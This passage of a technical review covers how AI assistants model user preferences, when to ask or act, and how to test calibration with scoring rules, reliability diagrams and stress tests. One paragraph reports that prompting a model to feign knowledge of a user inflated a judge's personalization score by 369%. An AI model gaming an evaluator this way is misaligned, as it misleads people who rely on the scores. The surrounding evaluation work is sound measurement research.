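In one example, CAPE first asked two users about a conversational tone. The first user wanted it and was asked about humor next, while the second rejected it and was asked about formal definitions. After five questions, CAPE had found all three of each user's preferences. A model trained by reinforcement learning asked both users the same five questions and found one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

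Bose and colleagues scored replies on a scale from 0%, for a generic reply, to 100%, for a reply written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. In tests on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions, CAPE reached 80.8% after five questions, and reinforcement learning reached 68.5%. Using the average preferences of earlier users, without asking anything, reached about 75.5%, so CAPE's five questions added only about five points. If the burden of answering a question outweighs a gain of about one point, the assistant would have done better to use the averages.

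Most of CAPE's advantage comes from the learned correlations. A version that kept the correlations but chose questions at random did nearly as well, and needed only one more question to catch up. All the users were simulated and answered consistently, so the gain with real people may be smaller.

Ranking questions by information gain also leaves out the stakes, so in the train example the seat question would come first. A designer can keep CAPE's belief distribution and rank the questions by the value of information instead, but then has to specify how much each kind of mistake matters.

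### Preferences the user hasn't mentioned

Ranking candidate questions doesn't help if the right question isn't among them. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, tested whether models can find hidden preferences by asking open questions. A simulated user had one to three preferences, answered truthfully and volunteered nothing. The model could ask up to ten questions, and it succeeded once one of its replies satisfied every preference.

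The results depended heavily on the topic. With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical care, but only 20–50% of the time on shopping. In one example, a user who avoids spicy food wanted restaurant recommendations in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked general questions and learned about this preference on its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about regions of India, local dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about diet until its fifth question. Asking about diet was more useful than asking about festivals because the answer can rule out many restaurants.

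The models also failed to use some preferences they had found. Their most common errors were neglecting a preference later in the conversation and applying it only partly in the final answer. The models were small even by 2025 standards, so their success rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

### When missing information doesn't matter

Asking a question is useless if the same action is best whatever the answer. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this case in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*. For example, a group is choosing an apartment, and the assistant doesn't know how one member ranks two of the options. If the same apartment wins under either ranking, the assistant should choose it. If the winner depends on the ranking, the assistant should ask. If no apartment meets both the budget and the commute limit, the assistant should propose the smallest permitted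 change to the limits, because learning more about preferences can't help.

The benchmark's tasks come in pairs, and only one task in each pair needs a question or a changed limit. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of 4,320 tasks, but 303 of its 321 errors were on tasks where it should simply have acted. Claude 5 Sonnet made 468 of its 551 errors on tasks of this kind.

On half of these tasks, Li and colleagues gave more detailed instructions that specified exactly what a response had to contain and asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. With these instructions, GPT-6 Astra got both tasks right in 95% of pairs, up from 86%, and Claude 5 Sonnet in 89%, up from 74%. Specifying the response alone accounted for about half or less of each gain. Designers can therefore add a simple check by having a model write out the best action under each possible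 preference before it asks.

The benchmark's rule ignores probabilities and consequences. It requires the assistant to ask whenever any possible preference calls for a different action, however unlikely that preference is. In the email example, the assistant would have to ask even if it were 99% confident. The rule works better as a first step, where the assistant acts if one action is best under every possible preference and otherwise calculates the value of asking.

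### What people want when a preference is in doubt

In ordinary conversation, models tend to make the opposite mistake and ask too little. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied three states of a preference. A preference is established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is thin or ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it. In their example, a user who has said she likes savory food starts trying nearby bakeries and eventually mentions that she now likes sweet things.

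An assistant can act on a user's preference, ask for missing information, check whether the preference still holds, offer options, or say that it is updating its view. For each of 500 dialogues in five languages, Dey and colleagues had three annotators choose the best reply.

| Strategy people preferred | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
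| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether it still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Update openly | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People clearly wanted direct action only when a preference was established, but they disagreed about what to do instead in other cases. Dey and colleagues therefore counted asking, checking and offering options as acceptable for an uncertain preference, and any strategy except acting on the old preference as acceptable for a revised one.

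The study is good evidence that people dislike unfounded confidence. But it probably understates how much they dislike being asked questions, because the annotators judged finished replies and never had to answer the questions themselves.

### Models act on the preference anyway

Dey and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 25,006 conversational turns with 250 invented users. In one test, each model chose from four replies, two of which used an acceptable strategy. In the other, each model wrote its own reply, and a panel of language models identified its main strategy.

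| Average over eight models | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable strategy, choosing a reply | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| Acceptable strategy, writing a reply | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Acceptable strategy, told which to use | 96.4% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Own reply mainly acts on the preference | 83% | 59% | 52% |

The models usually recognized a suitable reply but often didn't write one. Recognizing one is easier in part because guessing would be right half the time. But picking one of the five strategies at random would also have produced an acceptable reply 60% of the time for uncertain preferences and 80% for revised ones. The models did worse than that, except for GPT-5.4 on uncertain preferences, because by default they consistently acted on whatever preference they had. GPT-5.4 did best, with 62% for uncertain preferences and 68% for revised ones.

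Many replies acted on the preference and also included a question. When Dey and colleagues accepted a reply that contained any suitable strategy, the averages rose only to about 48% and 55%, so the scoring rule explains little of the failure.

The "strategy calibration" score measures a model's behavior, not the accuracy of its probabilities. A model could choose an acceptable strategy every time and still be right only 60% of the time when it claims 90% confidence. The score can therefore show that doubt affects what a model does, but not that the amount of doubt is right. It also treats a preference the same way whether an error would spoil a reply or an expensive trip.

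### Connecting the doubt to the reply

Five simple remedies had little effect. Worked examples raised the score by 3.5 points for uncertain preferences and 4.7 for revised ones, but lowered it by 3.4 for established ones. Explaining the strategies and asking for step-by-step reasoning had similar effects. These prompts mostly made the models more cautious, including when caution was unnecessary. Generating five replies and keeping the best hardly helped.

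The fifth remedy, telling the models the true state of each preference, raised the score by less than one point for uncertain and revised preferences. This fits the flight experiments, where stating the right probabilities in words hardly helped an untrained model.

Dey and colleagues looked for the cause in four open-weight models. Linear probes on the models' activations identified the state of the preference with 80.5% accuracy (33.3% by guessing) and the strategy the model was about to use with 70.0% accuracy (20% by guessing). But the two representations were almost unrelated, and removing or amplifying the signal for the state had no significant effect on the strategy. The models seem to represent uncertainty about the preference without using it to choose a reply, although the signal may have some effect in parts of the models that the researchers didn't examine.

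Training aimed at this connection worked better. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded good final replies, raised the four models' average score from 48.0% to 55.5%. The researchers then added a reward for matching people's preferred mix of strategies, measuring the match with a probe on the model's activations as it began to write. The score rose to 65.5%, and the gap between familiar and new kinds of users shrank from 11.5 to 6.5 points. A simulated user still accepted only 48% of the replies.

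A designer who can't retrain a model can instead use code to compare the probability with the threshold and tell the model whether to act, ask or offer options. When Dey and colleagues told the models which strategy to use, the models complied 95% of the time, and the simulated user accepted 59% of replies to uncertain preferences, up from 44%. The researchers supplied a strategy they knew to be acceptable, so a system that has to estimate the probability itself will do less well.

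### Setting aside a true preference

A system can be certain of a user's preference and still be wrong to act on it. In the coffee example from PairPref, the user clearly prefers hand-poured coffee, but the credit on the wristband covers only coffee from the urn. Recommending the hand-poured coffee is worth little if the user can't pay for it, so the value of an action has to depend on the situation as well as the preference.

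Lu and colleagues also found that models are better at choosing a suitable reply than at writing one. Given four replies to choose from, Claude Opus 5 picked suitable ones for both situations in 66% of pairs, and the other seven models did so in 24–60%. In the coffee case, Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply but didn't write a suitable one itself. Even for pairs where a model chose correctly, its written replies used the preference in both situations 72–92% of the time.

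Filtering memories by topic can't solve this problem. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations in 99% of pairs. A stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's success in written replies from 18% to 27%. But when the models chose replies instead of writing them, seven of the eight also used the preference less often where it was appropriate under the stricter prompt. Dey and colleagues found a similar general caution.

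Ignoring a preference often makes a reply no worse. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, compared personalized replies with generic ones, using facts about real users from their past conversations. Human judges rated the personalized reply no better in 54.6% of cases. The models also marked 20–40% more facts as relevant than people did. A generic reply should therefore be one of the assistant's options. If it is about as good as a personalized one, the assistant has no reason to ask about the preference.

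### The burden of questions

The 0.2 penalty for asking was an invented number, and asking would no longer be worthwhile if questions annoyed people much more than that. A designer can measure the actual burden by having an assistant question some users and answer others immediately. *Is That Clear?* (2026) used this design in a controlled experiment with three everyday decisions per participant. But the participants worked from written scenarios that listed the requirements, so they had the answers in front of them. Answering a question about a preference they had never considered would take more effort, so a test like this probably understates the burden.

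People also differ in whether they want to be asked questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of people asking an AI about their health, some liked being asked for context because it made the answers more relevant. Those who preferred direct answers mostly said that those answers were comprehensive and that they didn't need to narrow anything down. In one round of the study, only 1 of 10 participants directly answered the AI's questions, although nearly everyone had in an earlier round. Some of the questions came in the middle of a long answer, and one participant took them as rhetorical. A question helps only if the user answers it, so it should be short and easy to notice.

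Badly chosen questions can also do harm. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 29% of models' attempts to learn a user's preferences led to replies that fit the user worse than generic ones. Dong and colleagues note that questions can intrude on privacy, for example when they concern medical symptoms. They penalize every question equally, but a fifth question in a row is probably more annoying than the first, so the penalty should rise as a conversation goes on.

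The penalty that the assistant assigns to asking a question should also vary between people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training assistants to work within the effort that users choose to put in. A simpler version is to let Mara skip any question and to raise the penalty for asking her each time she does. If she skips often enough, the assistant will ask only when a mistake would be serious.

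### Options short of asking

Making an action reversible can remove the need to ask. Suppose the assistant drafts the email to Mara's sister instead of sending it, and having to switch to the other version reduces the value of the outcome by 0.3. A wrong guess is now worth 0.7 instead of −2, so acting is better than asking whenever the guess has more than a 33% chance of being right, down from 93%. With only two versions, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the assistant never needs to ask.

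The assistant should say what it assumed, for example by adding "I kept this short, but there is a longer version". Mara can then correct the guess without working out what went wrong. Her silence also becomes slightly better evidence that she is satisfied, because she knows she could ask for the longer version.

A hedge, such as a two-sentence answer with the detail underneath, can also be better than asking. If the hedge is worth 0.85 whichever length Mara prefers, the assistant should commit to one length only when it is more than 95% confident that she prefers it. But in the study by Dey and colleagues, when the preference was established, people chose the reply that offered options in only 4% of cases. An assistant that always hedges makes Mara read extra text even when her preference is established.

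Showing two versions of a reply gives the user more to read but produces better evidence of what they prefer. In the earlier example, Mara's choice of the brief version raised the odds that she prefers brevity by a factor of 4.5, while her silence after a brief reply raised them by a factor of only 1.2. Showing two versions is therefore most useful early on, when the user's choice will affect many later replies.

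People can also react to a draft when they wouldn't have known what to ask for. In another test by Tsaknakis and colleagues, models wrote summaries for a simulated user with three hidden preferences. When the user could only answer questions, the models succeeded in 64–80% of cases, depending on the model and the type of text. When each question came with a draft the user could comment on, the success rate was 80–100%. The drafts mostly didn't shorten the conversations, and a real user would have to read every one. The simulated user's preferences were also fully specified from the start, so the test can't show how much a draft helps someone who is still making up their mind.

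## Testing whether a user model is overconfident

The rules for acting and asking depend on accurate probabilities. To check the system's probabilities, a tester has to collect many forecasts of what users will do and compare them with what the users then did. Reading Mara's profile or judging a single reply isn't enough. Five steps cover the ordinary case, and six stress tests cover conditions in which user models tend to fail.

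### Step 1: forecast choices before they happen

Each forecast should be about an event that anyone can check, such as "The next time the assistant offers Mara two answers at work, she will pick the shorter one". "Mara likes brevity" is too vague to score. The system should store each probability before she chooses, and the tester should keep every forecast, including those too uncertain to act on.

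The tester also has to control what users see. At random, say one time in twenty, the assistant should offer both versions so that users' choices can provide evidence against "brief". It should randomize their order so that a habit of picking the first version doesn't look like a preference. The test users should be people whose data the designer didn't use to build or tune the system.

A belief distribution gives the forecast directly. A language model can state a probability, or the tester can read the probability it assigns to each possible answer if the developer makes that available. A store of single labels has no probabilities, so the tester has to measure how often such labels correctly predict the choices of one group of users and use that rate as the forecast for another group. If a belief distribution doesn't forecast better than labels with these added probabilities, it isn't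 worth the extra work.

### Step 2: score the forecasts with two rules

For a choice between two options, the usual scores are

log score = −ln(probability given to the option the user picked)

Brier score = (1 − probability given to the option the user picked)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose Mara picks the brief version 70% of the time.

| Forecast for "brief" | Average log score | Average Brier score |
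|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.93 | 0.27 |

If the user chooses "brief" 70% of the time, a forecast of 75% scores almost as well as a forecast of 70%, but a forecast of 95% scores worse than a forecast of 50%, which expresses no opinion. Accuracy would not show the difference between the 75% and 95% forecasts, because every forecast above 50% predicts "brief" and is right 70% of the time.

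Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its true belief. For the Brier score, this follows from a short calculation. If the forecast is p and the true rate is q,

average Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for a wrong probability, and it is zero only when p equals q. The second is Mara's own variability, which no forecaster can remove. Lower scores are better, so without the square, the score would reward overconfidence. With a true rate of 70%, a forecast of 70% would then score 0.42 on average and a forecast of 100% would score 0.30.

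The two rules differ most on extreme forecasts. If a system is 99.9% sure and wrong, its Brier score is just under 1, but its log score is 6.9, and a failed forecast of 100% makes the log score infinite. The log score is therefore better at exposing rare forecasts that are nearly certain and wrong, but a few of them can dominate the average, so it helps to report both scores.

### Step 3: compare confidence with accuracy

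A reliability diagram helps to show whether a model with a poor score was overconfident, underconfident or just short of information, which the score alone doesn't show. The tester groups forecasts by confidence and plots the share of each group that came true against the group's average confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends placing each point at the group's average confidence instead of the middle of its range, and shows how to add error bars.

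Here is an example with 100 forecasts.

| Average confidence | Forecasts | Came true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 0 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the share of forecasts in each group:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.09

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the tester should also report average confidence minus accuracy. Here that is 81% − 72%, or 9 points of overconfidence.

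ECE can miss errors. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents a tool for inspecting forecasts, warns that overconfident and underconfident forecasts in the same group can cancel out. Suppose forecasts of 71% come true 80% of the time, and an equal number of forecasts of 79% come true 70% of the time. In a group that runs from 70% to 80%, the average forecast and the average outcome are both 75%, so the ECE is zero.

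The expected calibration error (ECE) can also be above zero for a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model makes ten forecasts of about 80% in each group, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.10. With 1,000 forecasts per group, the figure falls to about 0.01. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers the name "estimated calibration error", which seems right because the number always comes from a sample.

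In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) prove that any estimator of a squared version of ECE will, in some situations, be badly wrong on average, however large the sample. The worst cases require the gap between forecasts and actual frequencies to vary sharply across almost identical forecasts, which is unlikely in most real systems. Their alternative sorts the forecasts by probability instead of grouping them, subtracts each forecast from its outcome (1 or 0), and averages the products of neighboring differences. For a calibrated model, these products average zero. If a model forecasts 90% and is right 70% of the time, the differences average −0.2, so the products average about 0.04. The measure never overstates the squared calibration error on average, and it approaches the true value as data accumulate.

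*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) instead uses an algorithm that groups forecasts automatically, assuming that outcomes never become less frequent as forecasts rise. It then measures the part of the Brier score that comes from miscalibration.

With ordinary ECE, a tester can use simulation to check whether chance could explain the result. A computer draws an outcome for each forecast using its stated probability, then calculates the ECE of the whole set. Repeating this 1,000 times shows the range of scores a calibrated model would get on a sample of this size. If the real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Lane describes a more general version called consistency resampling, and points out that with enough data, every real system fails a test of perfect calibration. The size of the gap therefore matters more than whether it differs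 from zero.

The acceptable gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the decision. If a system is 95% confident about the email to Mara's sister but right 90% of the time, acting is worth 0.7 and asking 0.8, so the 5-point gap leads the system to act when it should ask. The same gap wouldn't change what the assistant should do about the length of an ordinary reply. Five points is a sensible default limit when nobody has worked out the stakes.

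### Step 4: split the results

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its predictions for every user, and it is right 95% of the time for half the users and 65% of the time for the rest. Its pooled accuracy is 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated even though it is overconfident by 15 points for the second half.

Test results are worth splitting in at least three ways. Splitting them by the amount of evidence about each user shows whether the model is less accurate for new users and whether its confidence is lower to match. Splitting them by type of user, such as by language, age or how unusual their tastes are, shows which users the model gets wrong most often. Splitting them by how long ago a preference was expressed shows whether the model assigns as much confidence to a preference inferred from a remark made last year as to one from last week.

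These splits can still miss groups nobody thought of. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, a stricter standard that requires calibration in every sufficiently large group that a chosen family of simple rules can pick out, for example all combinations of four attributes. Calibration for each individual would require nearly perfect predictions, which a small sample can't support.

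*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of the worst group. When there are many small groups, the worst one looks bad by chance even if the model is well calibrated. With 20 groups of 50 forecasts each, a perfectly calibrated model that gives a probability of 80% every time would typically show a gap of about 12 points between the forecast and the observed rate in its worst group. The tester can avoid this bias by finding suspicious groups in one half of the data and measuring their gaps in the other half.

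### Step 5: check that the model tells users apart

A model can pass every test so far and still be useless. Suppose half of all users pick the brief version 90% of the time and the other half pick it 30% of the time. A model that forecasts 60% for everyone has an overall ECE of zero, and so does a model that forecasts 90% for the first group and 30% for the second. The first model has a Brier score of 0.24, and the second has a score of 0.15.

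AUC measures only this ability. It is the probability that the model gives a higher forecast to a random case where the user picked "brief" than to a random case where the user didn't, with ties counting as half. The constant forecast gets 0.50 and the personal one 0.81. The tester can also give the model another user's history. If the forecasts don't get worse, the model isn't using information specific to the user. A user model fails this step unless it beats both the population average and the user's own past rate.

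*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on real people. Language models were given 3 to 72 earlier reactions from a reader of RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site, and predicted whether that reader would like or dislike a comment. The test covered 13,759 reactions from 783 readers who were not in the training data.

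| Forecaster | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 49.1% | 0.61 | 0.281 | 0.165 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6% | 0.59 | 0.294 | 0.200 |
| Ministral 3 3B, trained on the task | 70.9% | 0.76 | 0.188 | 0.009 |
| Ministral 3 8B, trained on the task | 75.8% | 0.83 | 0.162 | 0.006 |

Without training, the larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but worse calibrated. Its average confidence was about 74%, 20 points above its accuracy, and it was nearly as confident when wrong (72%) as when right (75%). Both untrained models had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% on every comment.

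The simple baseline that beat them, which used each reader's own record, was weak too. Likes made up 61% of all reactions in the dataset, and forecasting 61% for every reader would have scored slightly better, at about 0.24. The untrained models' probabilities were badly wrong, but both models had a higher AUC than the baseline, so the order of their forecasts contained some information about readers. Training on other readers' reactions improved both the probabilities and the order.

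With longer histories, the untrained 8B model was more accurate and less confident. It was therefore most overconfident where it had the least evidence, a pattern that splitting results by amount of evidence should catch. After training, both accuracy and confidence rose with history length. Readers with long histories are also more active, so some of these differences may reflect the kind of reader rather than how much evidence the model had.

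The study covers one website and two small models, and its ECE figures pool all readers. An ECE of 0.006 is excellent, but opposite errors in different groups could cancel out, as in the 80% example. The study also doesn't show that larger models are generally worse calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scored the stated confidence of leading models with the Brier rule, found that size and more reasoning generally improved calibration, although newer models weren't always better. However, it tested general question answering, not predictions about individual users.

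### Recommenders whose confidence barely moves

A stated confidence is useful only if it changes with the chance of being right. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had four language models recommend ten items to each user and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The test covered about 300 users in each of three catalogues (films, toys and local businesses). Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 for every combination of model and catalogue, while the share of recommended titles that existed in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. All four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys, by 24 to 43 points.

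Filtering out the least confident recommendations also did little to help. Ravikumar tried four levels of strictness, and the share of nonexistent titles never fell by more than 1.65 points. It rose in 18 of 48 cases.

The audit measured only whether items existed, so it can't show how well the models predicted what users would like. The confidence question was also a poor match for the outcome, as Ravikumar acknowledges, because the models probably rated the general quality of their suggestions. A prompt that referred to the catalogue raised one model's confidence about local businesses from 75 to 86 and lowered another's from 67 to 53, while the share of real titles rose for both. A tester should therefore ask the model for the probability of the exact event the test will score.

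Deciding whether the event happened can be just as hard. Different rules for matching titles, applied to the same recommendations, changed the measured rate of nonexistent toys by more than a factor of ten. Ravikumar checked the final method against 201 human judgments. Tests of user models need a similar check whenever software decides whether a reply "matched the preference".

Researchers have also tried to find out why a recommender is unsure. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDER*, start from the raw scores, called logits, that a language model gives to 100 candidate items, and treat them as amounts of evidence. "Data uncertainty" is high when the evidence is spread over many items. "Model uncertainty" is high when there is little evidence in total:

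model uncertainty = number of items / (total evidence + number of items)

Data uncertainty corresponds roughly to variability in the user, and model uncertainty to epistemic uncertainty. If both are high, the system favors popular items. If only model uncertainty is high, it tries some lower-ranked candidates. If only data uncertainty is high, it diversifies the list, and if both are low, it keeps the model's ranking. On film data, the user's next choice was in the top ten in 71% of cases, compared with 50% for a language model without this strategy.

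The gain is large, but the test may exaggerate it. The wrong candidates were random items the user had never interacted with, most of which are probably obscure, so favoring popular items helps more than it would in a real shop. Some evidence also suggests that the two uncertainty measures work as intended. Data uncertainty was higher for users with varied tastes than for users with consistent ones, though the difference was tiny, and model uncertainty was higher for fans of obscure items.

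However, longer histories lowered both measures, whereas true variability shouldn't shrink with more evidence. Adding the same constant to every logit would also change the model uncertainty without changing any predicted probability. Xu and colleagues scored only the quality of the rankings, so their results don't show whether items given a 70% probability are chosen 70% of the time.

### Six stress tests

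Average results come mostly from ordinary cases, so a tester should deliberately create difficult ones. The limits in this table are reasonable defaults, not agreed standards. A gap counts only if it is too large to be due to chance.

| Test | What the tester does | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | Cuts histories to 0, 1, 3 and 10 choices | Confidence exceeds accuracy by over 5 points at any length |
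| Counter-stereotypical users | Picks people whose choices go against their group's | It needs over twice as many choices as Bayes' rule to change its forecast |
| Contradictory evidence | Compares mixed histories with consistent ones of equal length | Confidence is no lower for mixed histories, or exceeds accuracy by over 5 points |
| Unannounced change | Joins one user's history to that of someone with the opposite preference | It still favors the old preference five choices later |
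| Abstention | Lets it predict only above 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence | Errors don't fall as the cut-off rises, or confidence exceeds accuracy by over 5 points |
| Cost of decisions | Turns forecasts into actions with known values | It loses more than always asking, or than acting on the population average |

When evidence is scarce, the tester should also add text that contains no new information, such as greetings or copies of an earlier remark. This text should leave the forecasts unchanged. If it raises the model's confidence, the model is treating the amount of text as evidence.

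Demanding calibration on counter-stereotypical users from the start would be unfair, because the tester has selected them precisely because a fair group prior favors the wrong answer for them. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* makes the general point that nobody can expect accuracy on a group that can be identified only afterwards. MirageBench included counter-stereotypical users, but it measured unsupported claims, not how fast a model corrects itself.

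How quickly a model corrects itself is a fairer measure. With the likelihoods from Mara's choices, one choice of "detailed" should lower a prior of 70% for "brief" to 23%. A model that still favored "brief" after two such choices would be relying more on the group's preferences than on the user's own choices.

To test how a model handles contradictory evidence, the tester needs real users with mixed histories, because the test depends on knowing what they chose next. The model should be more confident in its forecast for a user who chose brief responses eight times than for one who chose brief responses four times and detailed responses four times. If the model can explain the mixture by context, high confidence may still be justified, and the tester can check the explanation by measuring how accurate the forecasts are.

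Joining two people's histories gives the tester real choices and a known date of change, whereas HorizonBench had to simulate users to know that date. But the second person also writes differently and asks about other things, so the change may be easier to notice than a real change in one person's preferences. The tester should also run unaltered histories, because a model that drops an old preference after every odd choice would pass the test for change but constantly misjudge people who hadn't changed.

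In the abstention test, the tester should report how many cases remain at each cut-off. A model that is right 95% of the time but answers only one question in a thousand isn't much use. The recommenders in Ravikumar's audit would fail the test outright, because stricter cut-offs hardly reduced their errors.

The last test compares the assistant's score with that of an assistant given every preference. In the email example, the fully informed assistant gets 1 and one that always asks gets 0.8, a loss of 0.2. A system that is right 80% of the time but reports 95% confidence acts without asking and gets 0.4 on average, a loss of 0.6. If the designer corrected its reported confidence to 80%, it would ask and lose only 0.2, so overconfidence accounts for the other 0.4. This test also detects a fault that Dey and colleagues found, in which models recognize that a preference is uncertain but act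 on that preference anyway.

### Why one user can rarely settle the matter

Suppose a model claims 90% confidence about Mara's choices but is right only 70% of the time. The chance that it gets at least nine of ten right is

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.15

So a badly overconfident model will look perfect or nearly perfect about one time in seven. A model that is right 90% of the time can also look overconfident, because it will get seven or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time.

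Thirty choices would make the test much more reliable. A tester who rejected the model if it made seven or more errors would catch the overconfident one 84% of the time and wrongly reject the calibrated one about 3% of the time. But the model must have claimed about 90% confidence in its prediction of each choice. If Mara makes one such choice a week, the test takes about seven months, during which her preferences may change.

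A single person can't provide enough choices to detect smaller gaps. A tester needs about 590 independent choices for a 90% chance of detecting that a model with 80% confidence is right 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

### Pooling across users

The obvious solution is to combine users, but choices by the same person are not independent. If the model has misjudged Mara, it will probably be wrong about her repeatedly. The earlier correction for correlated clues applies here, with the model's errors on one user in place of the clues. For 100 users with 20 choices each and a correlation of 0.2, the correction divides the 2,000 choices by 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so they provide about as much information as 417 independent choices. The margin of error on an accuracy of 80% is then about 4 points, not 2. Detecting the gap between 80% and 75% would take about 140 such users. Adding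 users helps more than collecting extra choices from the same users. To get accurate error bars, a tester can use the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. The tester should resample whole users instead of single choices.

Heavy users can also dominate a pooled result. *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JARVIS-Bench, a test built on real people's daily logs. In one task, models predict when a person would welcome help. One model scored 71% when all 254 cases were pooled, but 45% when each of the 15 users was scored separately and the results were averaged. A tester should report both figures, because the first describes performance on the average case and the second describes performance for the average person.

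A model can have a good pooled result and still be overconfident about a particular user. Results for individual users are noisy, like the chatbot rankings that Gârbacea and colleagues computed from a few dozen votes per user.

A compromise is to start from the group and adjust for the individual. Suppose the model is overconfident by 5 points on average, the true gap varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 points, and Mara's ten choices show a gap of 30 points. If the model's accuracy is about 80%, her ten choices deserve a weight of about 0.38, so the best estimate for her is

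5 + 0.38 × (30 − 5) ≈ 15 points

That is enough reason for the assistant to ask her more often, but not to conclude that it has misjudged her completely.

### Judges and simulated users as substitutes

Recruiting hundreds of people is expensive, so researchers often use a language model in place of the user. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested an early version of this approach. A model read a description of a real person, predicted which of two answers that person preferred, and stated how certain it was. GPT-4 was right in 73% of cases from PRISM and 64% of cases from an opinion survey, compared with 50% for random guessing.

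Stated certainty predicted accuracy for some models. When GPT-4 gave a certainty of at least 80, it was right 91% of the time on PRISM, but only 120 of 991 cases met that threshold. GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on the opinion survey when it was certain than when it wasn't.

Those models are long out of date, but the descriptions were also part of the problem. It's hard to tell which drinks someone likes from knowing that they are a doctor. When people read the same descriptions, their majority vote was right on 63% of 300 survey questions, about the same as GPT-4's 62%. A better judge can't recover information that the descriptions leave out, so neither a model nor a stranger can replace the user's own choice as the standard.

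Judges can also reward the appearance of personalization. In *APM* (2026), telling a model to write as if it knew the user well, while giving it no information about the user, raised the judge's personalization score by 369%. An overconfident assistant might well score higher on such a test than a careful one.

Simulated users have a related fault. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of resemblance to human users, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators cooperated too readily, gave all their information at once and rarely objected to mistakes, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people.

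*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. The simulators represented speakers of African American English and Indian English least well, so a tester who relied on them would get the least reliable results for groups that Step 4 should protect.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports more encouraging results. In mathematics tutoring and document writing, simulators with detailed profiles of real users rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7. But this correlation shows only that the two put assistants in a similar order, while calibration depends on how often the predicted behavior actually occurs. If a simulated user follows its written preference 98% of the time and a real person does so 80% of the time, a 95% forecast would be 3 points underconfident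 for the simulated user and 15 points overconfident for the real person. Simulated users are therefore useful for comparing designs and finding faults in the stress tests, but the calibration figures have to come from real people.

JARVIS-Bench comes closer to that, though not as close as its description suggests. Forty-two people logged their daily lives for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 four-option questions about their preferences. The researchers had 54 models predict the answers. The models averaged 35% accuracy without any information about the person and 47% with the full log. The best, GPT-6 Astra, reached 55%, or 73% when it also got the person's profile and a vague summary of their survey answers.

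A language model wrote about half the events in those logs to fill gaps, and planted clues based on the person's survey answers. Zhang and colleagues tested four models with these synthetic events removed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34.7% with no log, 38.1% with only the real events and 49.1% with the synthetic ones added. Qwen3.6-27B showed the same pattern, and the weakest of the four did worse with only the real events than with no log. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the synthetic events strengthen the signal without creating it, but most of what the two stronger models appeared to learn from daily life came from those events, although removing them also removed context.

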